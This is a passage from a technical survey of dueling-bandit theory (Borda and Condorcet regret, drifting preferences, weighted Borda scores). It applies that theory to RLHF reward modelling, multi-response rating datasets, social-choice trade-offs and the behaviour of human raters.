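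A learner that knows nothing about the matrix cannot exploit this. Jamieson and colleagues draw that conclusion from their lower bound. Their example has entries of ¾, which lie outside the range the theorem covers, but the same argument works for such entries with a different constant.

### When a few opponents decide

Jamieson and colleagues therefore assume that a few opponents reveal most of the difference between the winner and any close rival. For each rival $i$, the partial gap is the sum of the winner's advantages over $i$ against the k opponents where the results of $i$ and the winner $i^*$ differ most, plus the winner's advantage in the direct match-up, $2(P(i^*,i) - \tfrac12)$. The assumption requires the absolute differences against any k other opponents to sum to at most a third of the partial gap.

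Their algorithm, Successive Elimination with Comparison Sparsity (SECS), repeatedly draws a random option and duels it against every remaining candidate. It drops a candidate if its estimated Borda score is clearly below another's, or if the partial gap clearly favours another candidate. With suitable settings, this multiplies the main term in the number of duels by about (k + 1)²/K. For the concentrated matrix, k = 1 is enough, and the number falls from order K² to K log K. They recommend k = 5 in practice, for which the theorem guarantees a reduction only with more than 36 options.

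Jamieson and colleagues tested SECS on two sets of web-search data with 136 and 46 document features. Each feature served as an option, since it ranks documents. For each duel between two features, they drew a pair of documents at random, and the feature whose order agreed with human relevance ratings won. If both features gave the same order, a coin toss decided the winner. They estimated preference matrices from these duels, then used the matrices to simulate duels in 75 runs per setting. For small k, SECS found the Borda winner with as few as half the duels the same algorithm needed without the partial-gap rule, and it never returned the wrong option.

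Two choices favour SECS in this test. The test omits one feature from the larger dataset because its Borda score was very close to the winner's, and near-ties make the problem hard. It also uses a threshold for the partial gap twelve times lower than the theorem requires, which speeds up elimination but voids the guarantee. The experiment is good evidence that a few opponents often suffice in this kind of data, but weaker evidence about the saving when the leaders are nearly tied.

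The same data are also relevant to the choice of objective. The larger dataset had no Condorcet winner, and in the smaller one the Condorcet winner had the second-highest Borda score.

One clear loss to any opponent is enough to rule out an option as the Condorcet winner, but not as the Borda winner, because the option may make up for that loss against others. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* uses this property of Condorcet winners by drawing on the margins between all pairs, including pairs that don't contain the winner. The number of duels then depends on how hard it is to find informative pairs and to verify the result.

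### When the winner changes

So far, regret has compared the learner with one fixed option. If preferences drift, a designer may want the learner to keep up with the current winner. Dynamic regret measures this by comparing each duel with the best option of that round:

$$D_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl( \max_i b_t(i) - \tfrac12\bigl(b_t(x_t) + b_t(y_t)\bigr) \Bigr).$$

If the winner could change unpredictably in every round, no learner could keep dynamic regret below order T. The bounds therefore depend on how much preferences change. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, use two measures. One is the number of times the preference matrix changes. The other is the total size of the changes,

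$$V = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{i,j} \bigl|P_t(i,j) - P_{t-1}(i,j)\bigr|,$$

which adds up the largest movement of any entry from each round to the next.

Their Borda bounds were the first of this kind. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, improve them and prove matching lower bounds, apart from logarithms. Suppose the horizon consists of L equal phases and each phase is a new copy of the hard case with a new special option. A phase of T/L rounds forces a regret of order $K^{1/3}(T/L)^{2/3}$, so all L phases together force

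$$L \times K^{1/3} \Bigl(\frac TL\Bigr)^{2/3} = K^{1/3}\,L^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

The table gives the rates for ten options and a million duels, without constants or logarithms. The last column is the best possible rate for Condorcet regret, √(LKT), when every round has a Condorcet winner.

| Phases | Borda, Saha and Gupta | Borda, Suk and Agarwal | Condorcet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68,000 | 21,500 | 3,200 |
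| 8 | 127,000 | 43,100 | 8,900 |
| 64 | 265,000 | 86,200 | 25,300 |

If the number of phases grows eightfold, Borda regret doubles and Condorcet regret grows by a factor of 2.8. Preference changes therefore increase Borda regret proportionately less, but only because its rate is much worse to begin with.

### Gradual drift

A simple plan for gradual drift is to restart a worst-case algorithm such as Dueling-EXP3 every n rounds. Each block has a regret of order $K^{1/3}n^{2/3}$ against its best fixed option. That option also falls short of each round's leader, by at most twice the total change within the block. Over all the blocks, dynamic regret is at most of order

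$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,T}{n^{1/3}} + nV.$$

Shorter blocks add regret from relearning, while longer blocks add regret from out-of-date results. The two are equal at block length $n = K^{1/4}(T/V)^{3/4}$, which gives a dynamic regret of order $V^{1/4}K^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. Suk and Agarwal's lower bound has the same order whenever drift is large enough to matter, so with V known in advance, no algorithm has a better rate.

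For ten options, a million rounds and V = 1, the blocks are about 56,000 rounds long, and each of the two terms is also about 56,000. With fixed preferences, the rate is 21,500. The rate stays the same as with fixed preferences if the total drift is below about $(K/T)^{1/3}$, which is 0.02 here.

If preferences drift at a steady speed v per round, V equals vT and the average regret per round is of order $(Kv)^{1/4}$. With ten options and a drift of one percentage point every 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.06, and a longer horizon does not reduce it. A longer horizon also does not reduce the average regret when preferences change suddenly at regular intervals. If the winner changes every 10,000 rounds, the average for ten options stays at around 0.1.

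### Whether the learner must know the amount of change

The restart plan needs V to set its block length. Saha and Gupta's algorithms also reach their best rates only when the amount of change is known. For Condorcet regret, their bound is of order √(LKT) if the number of phases, L, is known and L√(KT) if it is not. With eight phases, ten options and a million rounds, these expressions are about 8,900 and 25,300.

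Suk and Agarwal's algorithm, Meta-BOSSE, reaches the optimal Borda rates without being given the number, size or timing of the changes, though it needs the horizon. It maintains a set of candidates and draws most of its duels from them. It also keeps drawing from all K options at a lower rate to estimate Borda scores. Meta-BOSSE drops a candidate whose estimated shortfall over some stretch of rounds is too large.

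To detect changes, Meta-BOSSE starts new copies of this procedure at random times. Each copy begins with all K options as candidates and runs for a set number of rounds, with short copies starting more often than long ones. After 100,000 rounds without a restart, a 64-round copy starts about once every 8,600 rounds and a 32,768-round copy about once every 69,000. If a copy detects that an option has done badly, Meta-BOSSE also removes that option from a shared list. An empty list means that no option has stayed good enough since the last restart, so the whole algorithm starts again.

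The bound counts only changes that matter for regret. An option has significant regret over a stretch of n rounds if its total shortfall reaches $K^{1/3}n^{2/3}$. (The printed definition uses the difference between the last and first round numbers instead of n, which makes every one-round stretch count as significant.) A new phase begins only when every option has had significant regret over some stretch within the current phase.

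With ten options, an option 0.1 behind the current leader needs 10,000 rounds to reach this level, while one that is always within 0.02 of the leader does not reach it even in a million rounds. The leader could therefore change in every round without adding a phase, as long as one option always stays close to the leader.

Meta-BOSSE's drawback is its computing time, which grows with KT², compared with KT for Saha and Gupta's Borda algorithm. For ten options and a million rounds, that is on the order of 10¹³ steps versus 10⁷. Suk and Agarwal leave open whether an algorithm can adapt to unknown changes without this extra computation.

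These results are for duels, but MiDEX's two-option method without the correction extends them to winner feedback under the pairwise-subset model. The bound rises by a factor of less than two, as it does for ordinary regret.

### Giving opponents different weights

A Borda score gives every opponent equal weight, which is hard to defend when some of the options are T-shirt designs that nobody would print. Suk and Agarwal allow the designer to choose a weight $w_j$ for each opponent, with the weights adding up to one:

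$$b_t(i, w) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\,P_t(i,j).$$

When the weights are known, the best possible rates for weighted Borda scores are the same as for ordinary ones, whether preferences stay fixed or drift. Reducing the weight of irrelevant options therefore does not worsen the rate. It does not improve the worst case either, because some group of at most half the options always carries at least half the total weight, and making these the bad options recreates the hard case.

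Putting all the weight on a Condorcet winner turns weighted Borda regret into Condorcet regret, but the learner does not know which option that is. Suk and Agarwal prove that no algorithm can keep both Borda and Condorcet regret below order T on every matrix, so the designer has to choose between the objectives in advance. The example with A, B and C from the first section shows the conflict, since settling on A adds Borda regret in every round and settling on B adds Condorcet regret.

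The conflict disappears if one option does better than all others against every opponent, because it then wins under any weights. In this case, Suk and Agarwal's method achieves regret of order $K^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ without knowing the weights. For ten options, this is about twice the rate with known weights.

### Later work

Suk and Agarwal's upper and lower bounds match apart from logarithms, so later work can improve the general rate under drift only by logarithmic factors. Two papers from 2025 study different problems instead. One of them, *GL-LowPopArt*, considers structured models like those of Wu and colleagues, in which a function μ turns a hidden score into a chance of winning. Wu and colleagues' bound grows as the smallest slope of μ shrinks. For the logistic function, the slope is 0.09 at a preference of 0.9 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so allowing the more extreme preference makes the inverse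 of the slope about nine times larger, even though the results become easier to predict. *GL-LowPopArt* gives a Borda regret bound that accounts for this lower variance. It describes earlier guarantees as needing either a fixed gap or this inverse-slope factor, but the worst-case bound for Dueling-EXP3 needs neither.

*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) covers problems in which the options shown also affect the situation the learner faces next. In a conversation, for example, the answers shown now may influence the next question. The paper keeps the Borda objective and allows preferences to change between episodes. The bandit bounds in this section do not cover problems where the options shown affect what comes next, because they assume that those options do not influence later preferences.

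## Learning from raters who pick the best of several responses

Every algorithm described so far learns by repeatedly showing the same K options, but a language model rarely generates the same response twice.

### What can serve as an option

The theory fits best when the options persist from round to round, as competing models, prompts, or policies (versions of a model after different training) do. Suppose a company has ten models and shows each user answers from several of them. Each model is an option, and $P_t(i,j)$ is the chance that the user in round t prefers model i's answer to model j's. The matrix changes from round to round because the questions do, but the theory covers this because it allows worst-case preferences. The Borda winner is the model that most often beats a randomly chosen rival over all the questions. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) uses duels to choose among prompts,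 without human labels.

Treating models as options also makes MiDEX's repeated slots less awkward. If the options were individual responses, a repeated slot would show the rater the same answer twice, but a model can write two different answers to the same question. Neither answer has a systematic advantage, so raters still choose each equally often on average.

When each new question comes with new responses, the learner faces a contextual version of the problem and must judge responses it has never shown by the features they share with earlier ones. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the quality of response y to question x is $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where φ is a known list of d features and θ is a list of d unknown weights. The learner then has to estimate only d numbers, however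 many responses there are. Wu and colleagues' Borda algorithms also use features to share information between options, but their set of options is fixed.

Regret is a better measure for a live service, where users read the poor responses, than for paid labelling. Raters for the Community Alignment dataset earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, regardless of how good the responses were. For paid labelling, the important measure is how many labels the learner needs to find the winner.

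### Datasets with more than two responses

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe Community Alignment, in which each rater picks the best of four responses. They separately surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), raters instead score each response. They see four responses to their opening message and two in each later turn.

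| Collection | People | Rounds | Responses per round | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 4, then 2 | Scores |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 4 | Best response |
| Five-country survey | 15,000 | about 300,000 | 4 | Best response |

In PRISM, the four opening responses come from four different models, but both responses in each later turn come from the model that the rater scored highest. If the options are models, these later turns compare an option with itself. They make up about 70 per cent of the rounds and add nothing to the comparison between models, although they help in learning which responses people like.

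Community Alignment covers many questions but has few choices for each. Its best-covered part consists of 2,582 sets of four responses, each with choices from at least ten raters. In the earlier example with ten options and a gap of 0.1, finding the Borda winner took about 2,600 duels. Ten choices are far too few to treat each question as a separate bandit problem, so a learner has to combine evidence across questions.

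The survey is closer to the bandit setting because the same options recur. Each person answered 20 of 60 questions, which gives roughly 1,000 choices per question in each country. These are enough to estimate each response's share of the choices to within about three percentage points.

### Testing the ceiling on winning

Under the pairwise-subset model, a response shown with three others can win at most half the time. Raters in Community Alignment exceeded this limit on attention tests, which each showed one relevant response and three irrelevant ones, such as a school essay beside a recipe, a joke and text about booking a cruise. Zhang and colleagues divided the raters into groups of 500 and let a group start the main task only after it had passed at least 85 per cent of its tests. Each group took about 470 tests, so the chance of reaching 85 per cent under the model is effectively zero.

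This rules out the model for sets with three obviously bad responses, but ordinary sets are less lopsided. The 2,582 sets with ten or more raters would allow a better test. Under the model, ten raters all pick the same response with probability at most 0.1 per cent, so we would expect fewer than three unanimous sets. If raters instead picked one response in each set 70 per cent of the time, and every set had exactly ten raters, we would expect about 70.

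### From choices to a reward model

Developers usually don't run a bandit algorithm on such data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. If a rater picks response k from a set of m, the Plackett-Luce fit adds this term to the loss:

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

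*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses this model for data that record only the best response. The alternative is to split the choice into m − 1 pairs, each with the chosen response as the winner, and to fit a Bradley-Terry-Luce model as if each pair had been a duel:

$$\sum_{j \neq k} \log\left(1 + e^{r(x,y_j) - r(x,y_k)}\right).$$

Zhu and colleagues compare fitting complete rankings of m responses directly with splitting each ranking into its m(m − 1)/2 pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They prove that, if the rankings follow Plackett-Luce and the reward is linear in known features, both methods converge to the true weights, and that fitting the full rankings is more efficient with enough data. When the responses are nearly equal in quality, splitting requires only about 6 per cent more rankings for the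 same accuracy with four responses, and 14 per cent more with nine.

When the data record only the winner and the responses are nearly equal, splitting loses almost nothing, because the two loss functions push the scores in the same direction and differ only in scale, so they give nearly the same estimates. If Plackett-Luce holds, splitting is also correct for unequal responses, because each pair's ratio of wins doesn't depend on what else is in the set. If Plackett-Luce doesn't hold, that ratio can be wrong, as it was when the pairwise-subset model turned a 90 per cent preference into 71 per cent.

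Splitting each choice into pairs makes a dataset look larger than it is. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) studies whether raters favour agreeable responses and splits 3,144 four-way choices from Community Alignment into 9,432 comparisons. Under Plackett-Luce, when the responses are nearly equal, these comparisons give only as much information about the rewards as about 4,700 independent duels. Treating them as independent would make error bars on the rewards about 30 per cent too narrow. The paper's own result does not depend on this, because the chosen response was more agreeable in 16.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from zero even if the pairs were independent.

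Asking for a complete ranking would help more than changing the fit, though ranking takes the rater longer than picking the best response. Under the same assumptions, a ranking of four responses is worth about 3.8 duels, compared with 1.5 for the best pick alone. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation that people be asked to compare no more than seven options.

### When the data are already fixed

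A bandit learner can test an option further if it looks good on little evidence, but a reward model is fitted to existing data, so a rarely compared response may get the highest score by luck. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons there are.

Their remedy is pessimism, which means the learner subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate and chooses the option with the highest remaining value. In the same case, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. If the learner can still collect data, they suggest the opposite: comparing the pair whose difference in features is least well covered by past comparisons. BETC-GLM does something close to this in its exploration phase.

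### Why reward learning ranks by Borda score

A reward model fitted to duels often ranks responses by their Borda scores, even though neither of these fits is defined in terms of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for data with hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, most obviously the rater's identity. If 60 per cent of raters always prefer a to b and the rest always prefer b to a, the reward model can learn only that P(a, b) = 0.6.

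Their theorem considers K responses to one question and makes three assumptions:

- The data are unlimited.
- Raters compare pairs drawn uniformly at random.
- The reward model can give each response any score, with a small penalty, of strength λ, on large scores.

The proof takes only a few lines. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response a, this gives

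$$\sum_{b \neq a} P(a,b) = \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{r(b) - r(a)}} + \frac{\lambda K(K-1)}{2}\, r(a).$$

The left side is K − 1 times the Borda score of a. If we add one half to both sides, to count a duel of a against itself, the right side becomes the same increasing function of r(a) for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore always has a higher reward. This holds even if the raters do not follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which the loss comes from.

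Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data. The options were numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, the utility of a was a. From 0.8 upwards, the utility was either 2a or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. Average utility therefore rises steadily with a, but the Borda score climbs to 0.9 just below 0.8 and then drops to 0.45, because the high options lose to every option below 0.8 half the time. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores instead of average utility.

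Real training meets the three assumptions only roughly. A neural network has to give similar responses similar scores, and a dataset contains only a few of the possible responses to each question. The more often a language model writes a response, the more comparisons that response appears in. If each pair consists of two independent draws from the same source and training puts no penalty on scores, the derivation still works, but each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears. The reward model then ranks responses by a weighted Borda score of the kind Suk and Agarwal study, but the sampling process sets the weights instead of a designer.

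Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, so the criterion is a hidden context. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response higher than a safe one on prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards.

| Training data | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
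|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model lies between the other two. This is consistent with the theorem, but many other ways of averaging would also put it there, so the simulation is better evidence for Borda in particular. The HH-RLHF experiment is more useful for showing what a single score hides. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that estimate a distribution of scores for each response. Judging responses by the low end of that distribution cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4 per cent, with accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2 per cent.

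### Picking from larger sets can change the winner

The theorem covers pairwise comparisons. Suppose raters instead pick the best response from random sets of m, and a developer fits a Plackett-Luce model to their choices. The same argument about derivatives shows that the fitted rewards rank responses by how often they win such sets. With m = 2, this ranking is the Borda order. With m = K, every rater sees all the responses, so the response that the most raters rank first wins, as in plurality voting.

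An example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows the difference. Two of five people rank red first, green second and blue third, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green third.

| Method | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duels won, each person judging each pair once | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Wins when each person picks the best of three | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The same rater preferences make red the winner under Borda and blue the winner under best-of-three. Splitting the best-of-three choices into pairs still puts blue first, so it doesn't restore the Borda order. A developer who collects four-way choices and expects the Borda winner may therefore get a different winner when raters disagree systematically.

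The difference disappears under the pairwise-subset model, because an option's win rate over random sets is proportional to its Borda score. It also disappears under a single Plackett-Luce model, where one set of weights determines both orders. MiDEX avoids the problem by never showing more than two different options at a time, so each choice is in effect a duel.

### The case for Borda

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile across raters. Its percentile for one rater is the share of the pool that the rater likes less, counting ties as half. A response that everybody likes fairly well can therefore beat one that many people love and many dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as favouring consensus candidates. In the colour example, red is a reasonable choice for a chatbot that has to give everyone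 the same answer, because nobody ranks red last, while two of the five people rank blue last.

Percentiles also limit the influence of strong feelings, because a rater who cares a great deal about one response can raise it no higher than the top of their own ranking. Maximising average utility risks serving the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues point out could be dangerous.

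In many cases the two aims agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that both aims give the same ranking of responses if the differences between raters act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. Borda is then a good way to average out random error, and it becomes controversial only when raters disagree for lasting reasons.

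### Intensity and majorities

Limiting the influence of strong preferences can also do harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to each low-income student and makes every other student 1 unit worse off. If 80 per cent of users have high incomes, including the information benefits students by 1.2 units on average, but a response that includes it loses 80 per cent of duels against one that leaves it out.

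A different voting rule would not solve this, because duels don't record how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method using only such comparisons can always rank options by average utility, even with unlimited data. A developer who wants to protect the low-income students needs other information, such as ratings of how much an answer helped or a record of who the raters were.

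*Jackpot!* objects from the other direction, since three of the five people prefer blue to both alternatives and Borda still picks red. Its title refers to a maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no rival beats the lottery's choice more than half the time. If one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so here it picks blue. The objection is strongest when there are few options and a clear majority. It is weaker when the majority is slim and the minority strongly dislikes its choice, although duels cannot show how strong that dislike is.

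Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda also rewards misreporting. If the three people who prefer blue falsely rank red below green, red's total falls from 7 to 4, green's rises to 5, and blue wins with 6.

### Dependence on the candidate pool

Red's win also depends on green being in the pool. Without green, blue beats red three to two. The first section showed the same effect with three abstract options, but it is more troubling here because the pool usually depends on which responses a language model tends to sample.

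Sampling the same kind of answer more often can help it in duels but hurt it in best-of-four choices. Suppose three responses almost identical to blue are added, and duels between the copies are even. Red then wins 13 duels and each blue response wins 13.5, so blue becomes the Borda winner. Under plurality, if a set contains two blue responses and the three people who prefer blue divide evenly between them, each blue response gets 1.5 wins on average and red leads with two.

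*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding an exact copy of a response should leave the whole reward function unchanged. This is stricter than the usual requirement in voting theory, which concerns only the winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) considers near-copies and reports that standard reward learning is not robust to them. A weighted loss, in which responses with many close neighbours count for less, restores robustness if preferences change smoothly as responses change. In the example, dividing blue's weight among its four copies makes red the winner again. The method requires a measure of similarity between responses, and a poor measure could treat two answers as copies when they differ in important ways.

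Reweighting can't supply responses that are missing from the pool. Zhang and colleagues compared people's choices with the output of 21 language models on two dimensions of values, traditional versus secular and security versus self-expression. When they sampled four responses independently from one model, the set contained a traditional response only 15 per cent of the time and a security-oriented one 30 per cent, averaged over the models. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent.

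They then trained models towards each end of the two dimensions. The fine-tuned models beat the originals in little more than half of comparisons when trained on independently sampled responses, and in about 70 to 90 per cent when trained on diverse ones. The same language model supplied the training labels and judged the results, so people might not have noticed as large a change. The experiment is still good evidence that the choice of candidate responses can matter more than the learning algorithm. Community Alignment uses the diverse method, which should also reduce vote-splitting between near-identical responses.

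The pool may also change during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that the candidates in an election form a fixed list, while a language model changes as developers collect data. If opponents come from the current model, each update changes the Borda scores of all responses. The learner then affects its own target, and the regret bounds do not cover this case.

Borda's dependence on the pool of alternatives is tolerable when choosing among ten fixed models, since somebody decides which models to include and can defend the list. For free-form responses, this dependence is a stronger objection to Borda than the occasional defeat of a majority favourite. Developers who use Borda should choose the opponents and their weights deliberately instead of leaving them to the sampler.

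### Borda count with language models as voters

In practice, the importance of the voting rule depends on how much the voters disagree. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina et al. (2026) had language models rank the human values expressed in ethnographic research material, then combined the rankings of three models at a time. The combined rankings improved on the average single model by 8 to 10 points on two measures of accuracy and by 6 to 8 on a third. Borda count and majority vote produced the largest gains, which were nearly identical.

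Three language models may agree with each other far more than several thousand people in five countries do, in which case the rule would have little effect on the result. Kostina et al. also combined complete rankings, so their experiment does not test how well a learner can find the Borda winner from single choices or how much regret it would have while learning.

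## How raters behave, and which guarantee covers them

The regret bounds represent raters only as a preference matrix for each round. Fixed-preference bounds require this matrix to stay the same in every round. Worst-case bounds allow any sequence of matrices, as long as the sequence doesn't depend on what the learner shows. When a subset contains three or more different options, both kinds of bound also need a choice model. Even well-meaning raters can violate these conditions.

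| Behaviour | Fixed-preference bounds | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random error at a steady rate | Apply | Apply |
| Stable disagreement, with a new random rater each round | Apply to the average | Apply to the average |
| New raters, fatigue, learning, new instructions | Usually fail | Apply if the changes do not depend on what the learner showed |
| Reactions to earlier comparisons | Fail | Do not apply as stated |
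| Position effects | Apply if the order is random | Apply if the order is random |
| Context effects among three or more options | Choice model fails | Choice model fails |
| Deliberate manipulation | Fail | Apply, with extra regret |

### Random error

Raters often contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If a rater has a favourite in each pair and picks it with probability p, two judgments agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. With so few comparisons, p could be from about 0.69 to 0.88.

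*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who judges carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. The learner then faces the matrix

$$\eta\,P(i,j) + \frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

If a rater is careful with probability η = 0.6, always picks the favourite when careful, and otherwise tosses a coin, they pick the favourite with probability p = 0.8. The coin tosses pull every Borda score towards one half by the same factor, so the winner stays the same. But a gap of 0.1 between scores shrinks to 0.06, so finding the winner takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons.

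Errors do more harm when they fall mainly on close pairs, and the returning raters were less consistent about responses they had called only slightly better. Suppose that, with care, raters would prefer A to B and A to C with probability 0.6 each, and B to C with probability 0.75. A is then the Borda winner, with a score of 0.6 against 0.575 for B. If errors halve the two narrow margins and leave the wide one alone, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.6. The bounds still hold, but they apply to the choices raters actually make, so they are for finding B rather than A.

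Some inconsistency may not be error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that a rater who picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. The bandit model can represent this as P(A, B) = 0.75, as long as the learner's earlier choices do not determine the context.

### Stable disagreement

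Raters who never change their minds can still disagree with each other. If each round's rater is a fresh random draw from an unchanging pool, the learner faces the pool's average matrix every time. Here 60 per cent of raters belong to one group and 40 per cent to another:

| | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| A beats C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
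| C beats B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Borda score of A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Borda score of B | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Borda score of C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A learner that settles on C has no further regret, even though C is 0.25 below each group's favourite. The average also makes A and C look evenly matched, although each group clearly prefers one to the other.

Averaged choices can look less consistent than the choices of the people being averaged. Each group satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but the average does not. On average, A ties with C and C beats B with probability 0.6, yet A beats B with probability only 0.58. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in choices among 17 snack foods. The combined choices did not fit a single scale of value for everyone, but differences between people were enough to explain all the violations.

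Drawing a new rater each round matters because people usually judge many items in a row. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, according to Zhang and colleagues. In the example, 67 duels between A and random opponents, all judged by one rater, give the learner about as much information about A's average score as two or three duels judged by different people. Confidence intervals that treat the 67 results as independent are therefore far too narrow. Worst-case bounds still apply if the order of the raters does not depend on what the learner shows.

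Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured disagreement in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons among six language models. Two crowd workers and two experts labelled each comparison. The two experts gave different labels 50.1 per cent of the time. In 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers, but in 9.2 per cent of these the two groups chose opposite winners. Jha calls this figure a floor, but it covers only about a quarter of the data, and the roughly 265 reversals make up 2.5 per cent of all comparisons. With only one label per person for each comparison, lasting disagreement cannot be separated from random error without asking the same people again.

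Low agreement can also lead researchers to remove raters. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, collected 47,320 judgments from 420 people who compared answers based on retrieved documents. Agreement averaged 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.41 after they dropped roughly the quarter of raters with the lowest estimated competence. They estimated competence from the judgments themselves, so they may also have removed careful people with minority views. If so, the learner would find the Borda winner for the remaining raters rather than for the whole group.

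### Changes over time

In the two-group example, A overtakes C once the first group makes up more than 61.5 per cent of the pool, so hiring a few different people could change the winner. Jha's data suggest that such changes usually make little difference when the options are whole models. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points and left their ranking unchanged. Even if the two pools had picked different winners, the crowd's winner would have had a win rate among experts at most 4.9 points below that of the experts' own winner.

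Individual raters change too, though the evidence comes mostly from labelling tasks and small samples:

- *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows crowd workers who each labelled 200 images. One improved early on, stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The paper selected three workers for their clear drift, so it does not show how common this is.
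- In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people gave longer runs of identical labels in later batches, a possible sign of fatigue. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, and the trend was clear for two of them.
- One of two raters in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a common sentence pattern, labelled 5.6 per cent of recent examples "annoying" in one batch and 10 per cent in another, on different days. The rate was flat within each batch.

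Gienapp and colleagues found that agreement among raters was almost the same in the first and second halves of their questionnaires. This is weak evidence against drift, because raters could all shift in the same direction and still agree as often as before, and because a questionnaire took only about 25 minutes.

If fatigue only makes raters choose at random more often, every option's lead shrinks by the same factor and the Borda winner stays the same in every round. For example, if the share of careful judgments falls steadily from 90 to 50 per cent during each session, a gap of 0.1 under fully careful judgment shrinks, but its average from the first round to any later round is still at least 0.07. This satisfies the fixed-gap condition of Saha and colleagues even though the matrix keeps changing.

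New instructions can have a less predictable effect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether the wording of a question could steer people's answers towards a chosen model of preference, by randomly assigning them different versions of a question about which path they preferred. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites this work as evidence that simple changes of wording or display shift raters' preferences.

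Worst-case bounds cover all these changes if they follow a schedule set in advance. As stated, the bounds do not cover cases where a developer rewrites the instructions after seeing the results, or where users leave because they disliked the answers. Fatigue is a borderline case, since long or nearly identical responses may tire people faster. A guarantee for tracking a changing winner requires the drift bounds described earlier.

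### Reactions to earlier comparisons

An earlier comparison can directly affect the next one. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater noticed texts seemed more objective after several highly subjective ones. That is one person's impression, but the paper cites studies that report similar sequence effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech.

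What people believe they chose may also influence their later choices. Wu had 50 people compare AI responses and explain some of their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and in 91 per cent of those trials they did not object. Wu cites earlier experiments on faces in which such swaps influenced later choices, but did not measure this effect for AI responses.

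Part of the worst-case guarantee still holds under such reactions. MiDEX's estimates are correct on average as long as the matrix for a round does not depend on that round's random draw, even if it depends on earlier ones, so the bound on expected regret holds against any option fixed in advance. It does not necessarily hold against the option that turns out best, because the learner's random choices now affect which option that is.

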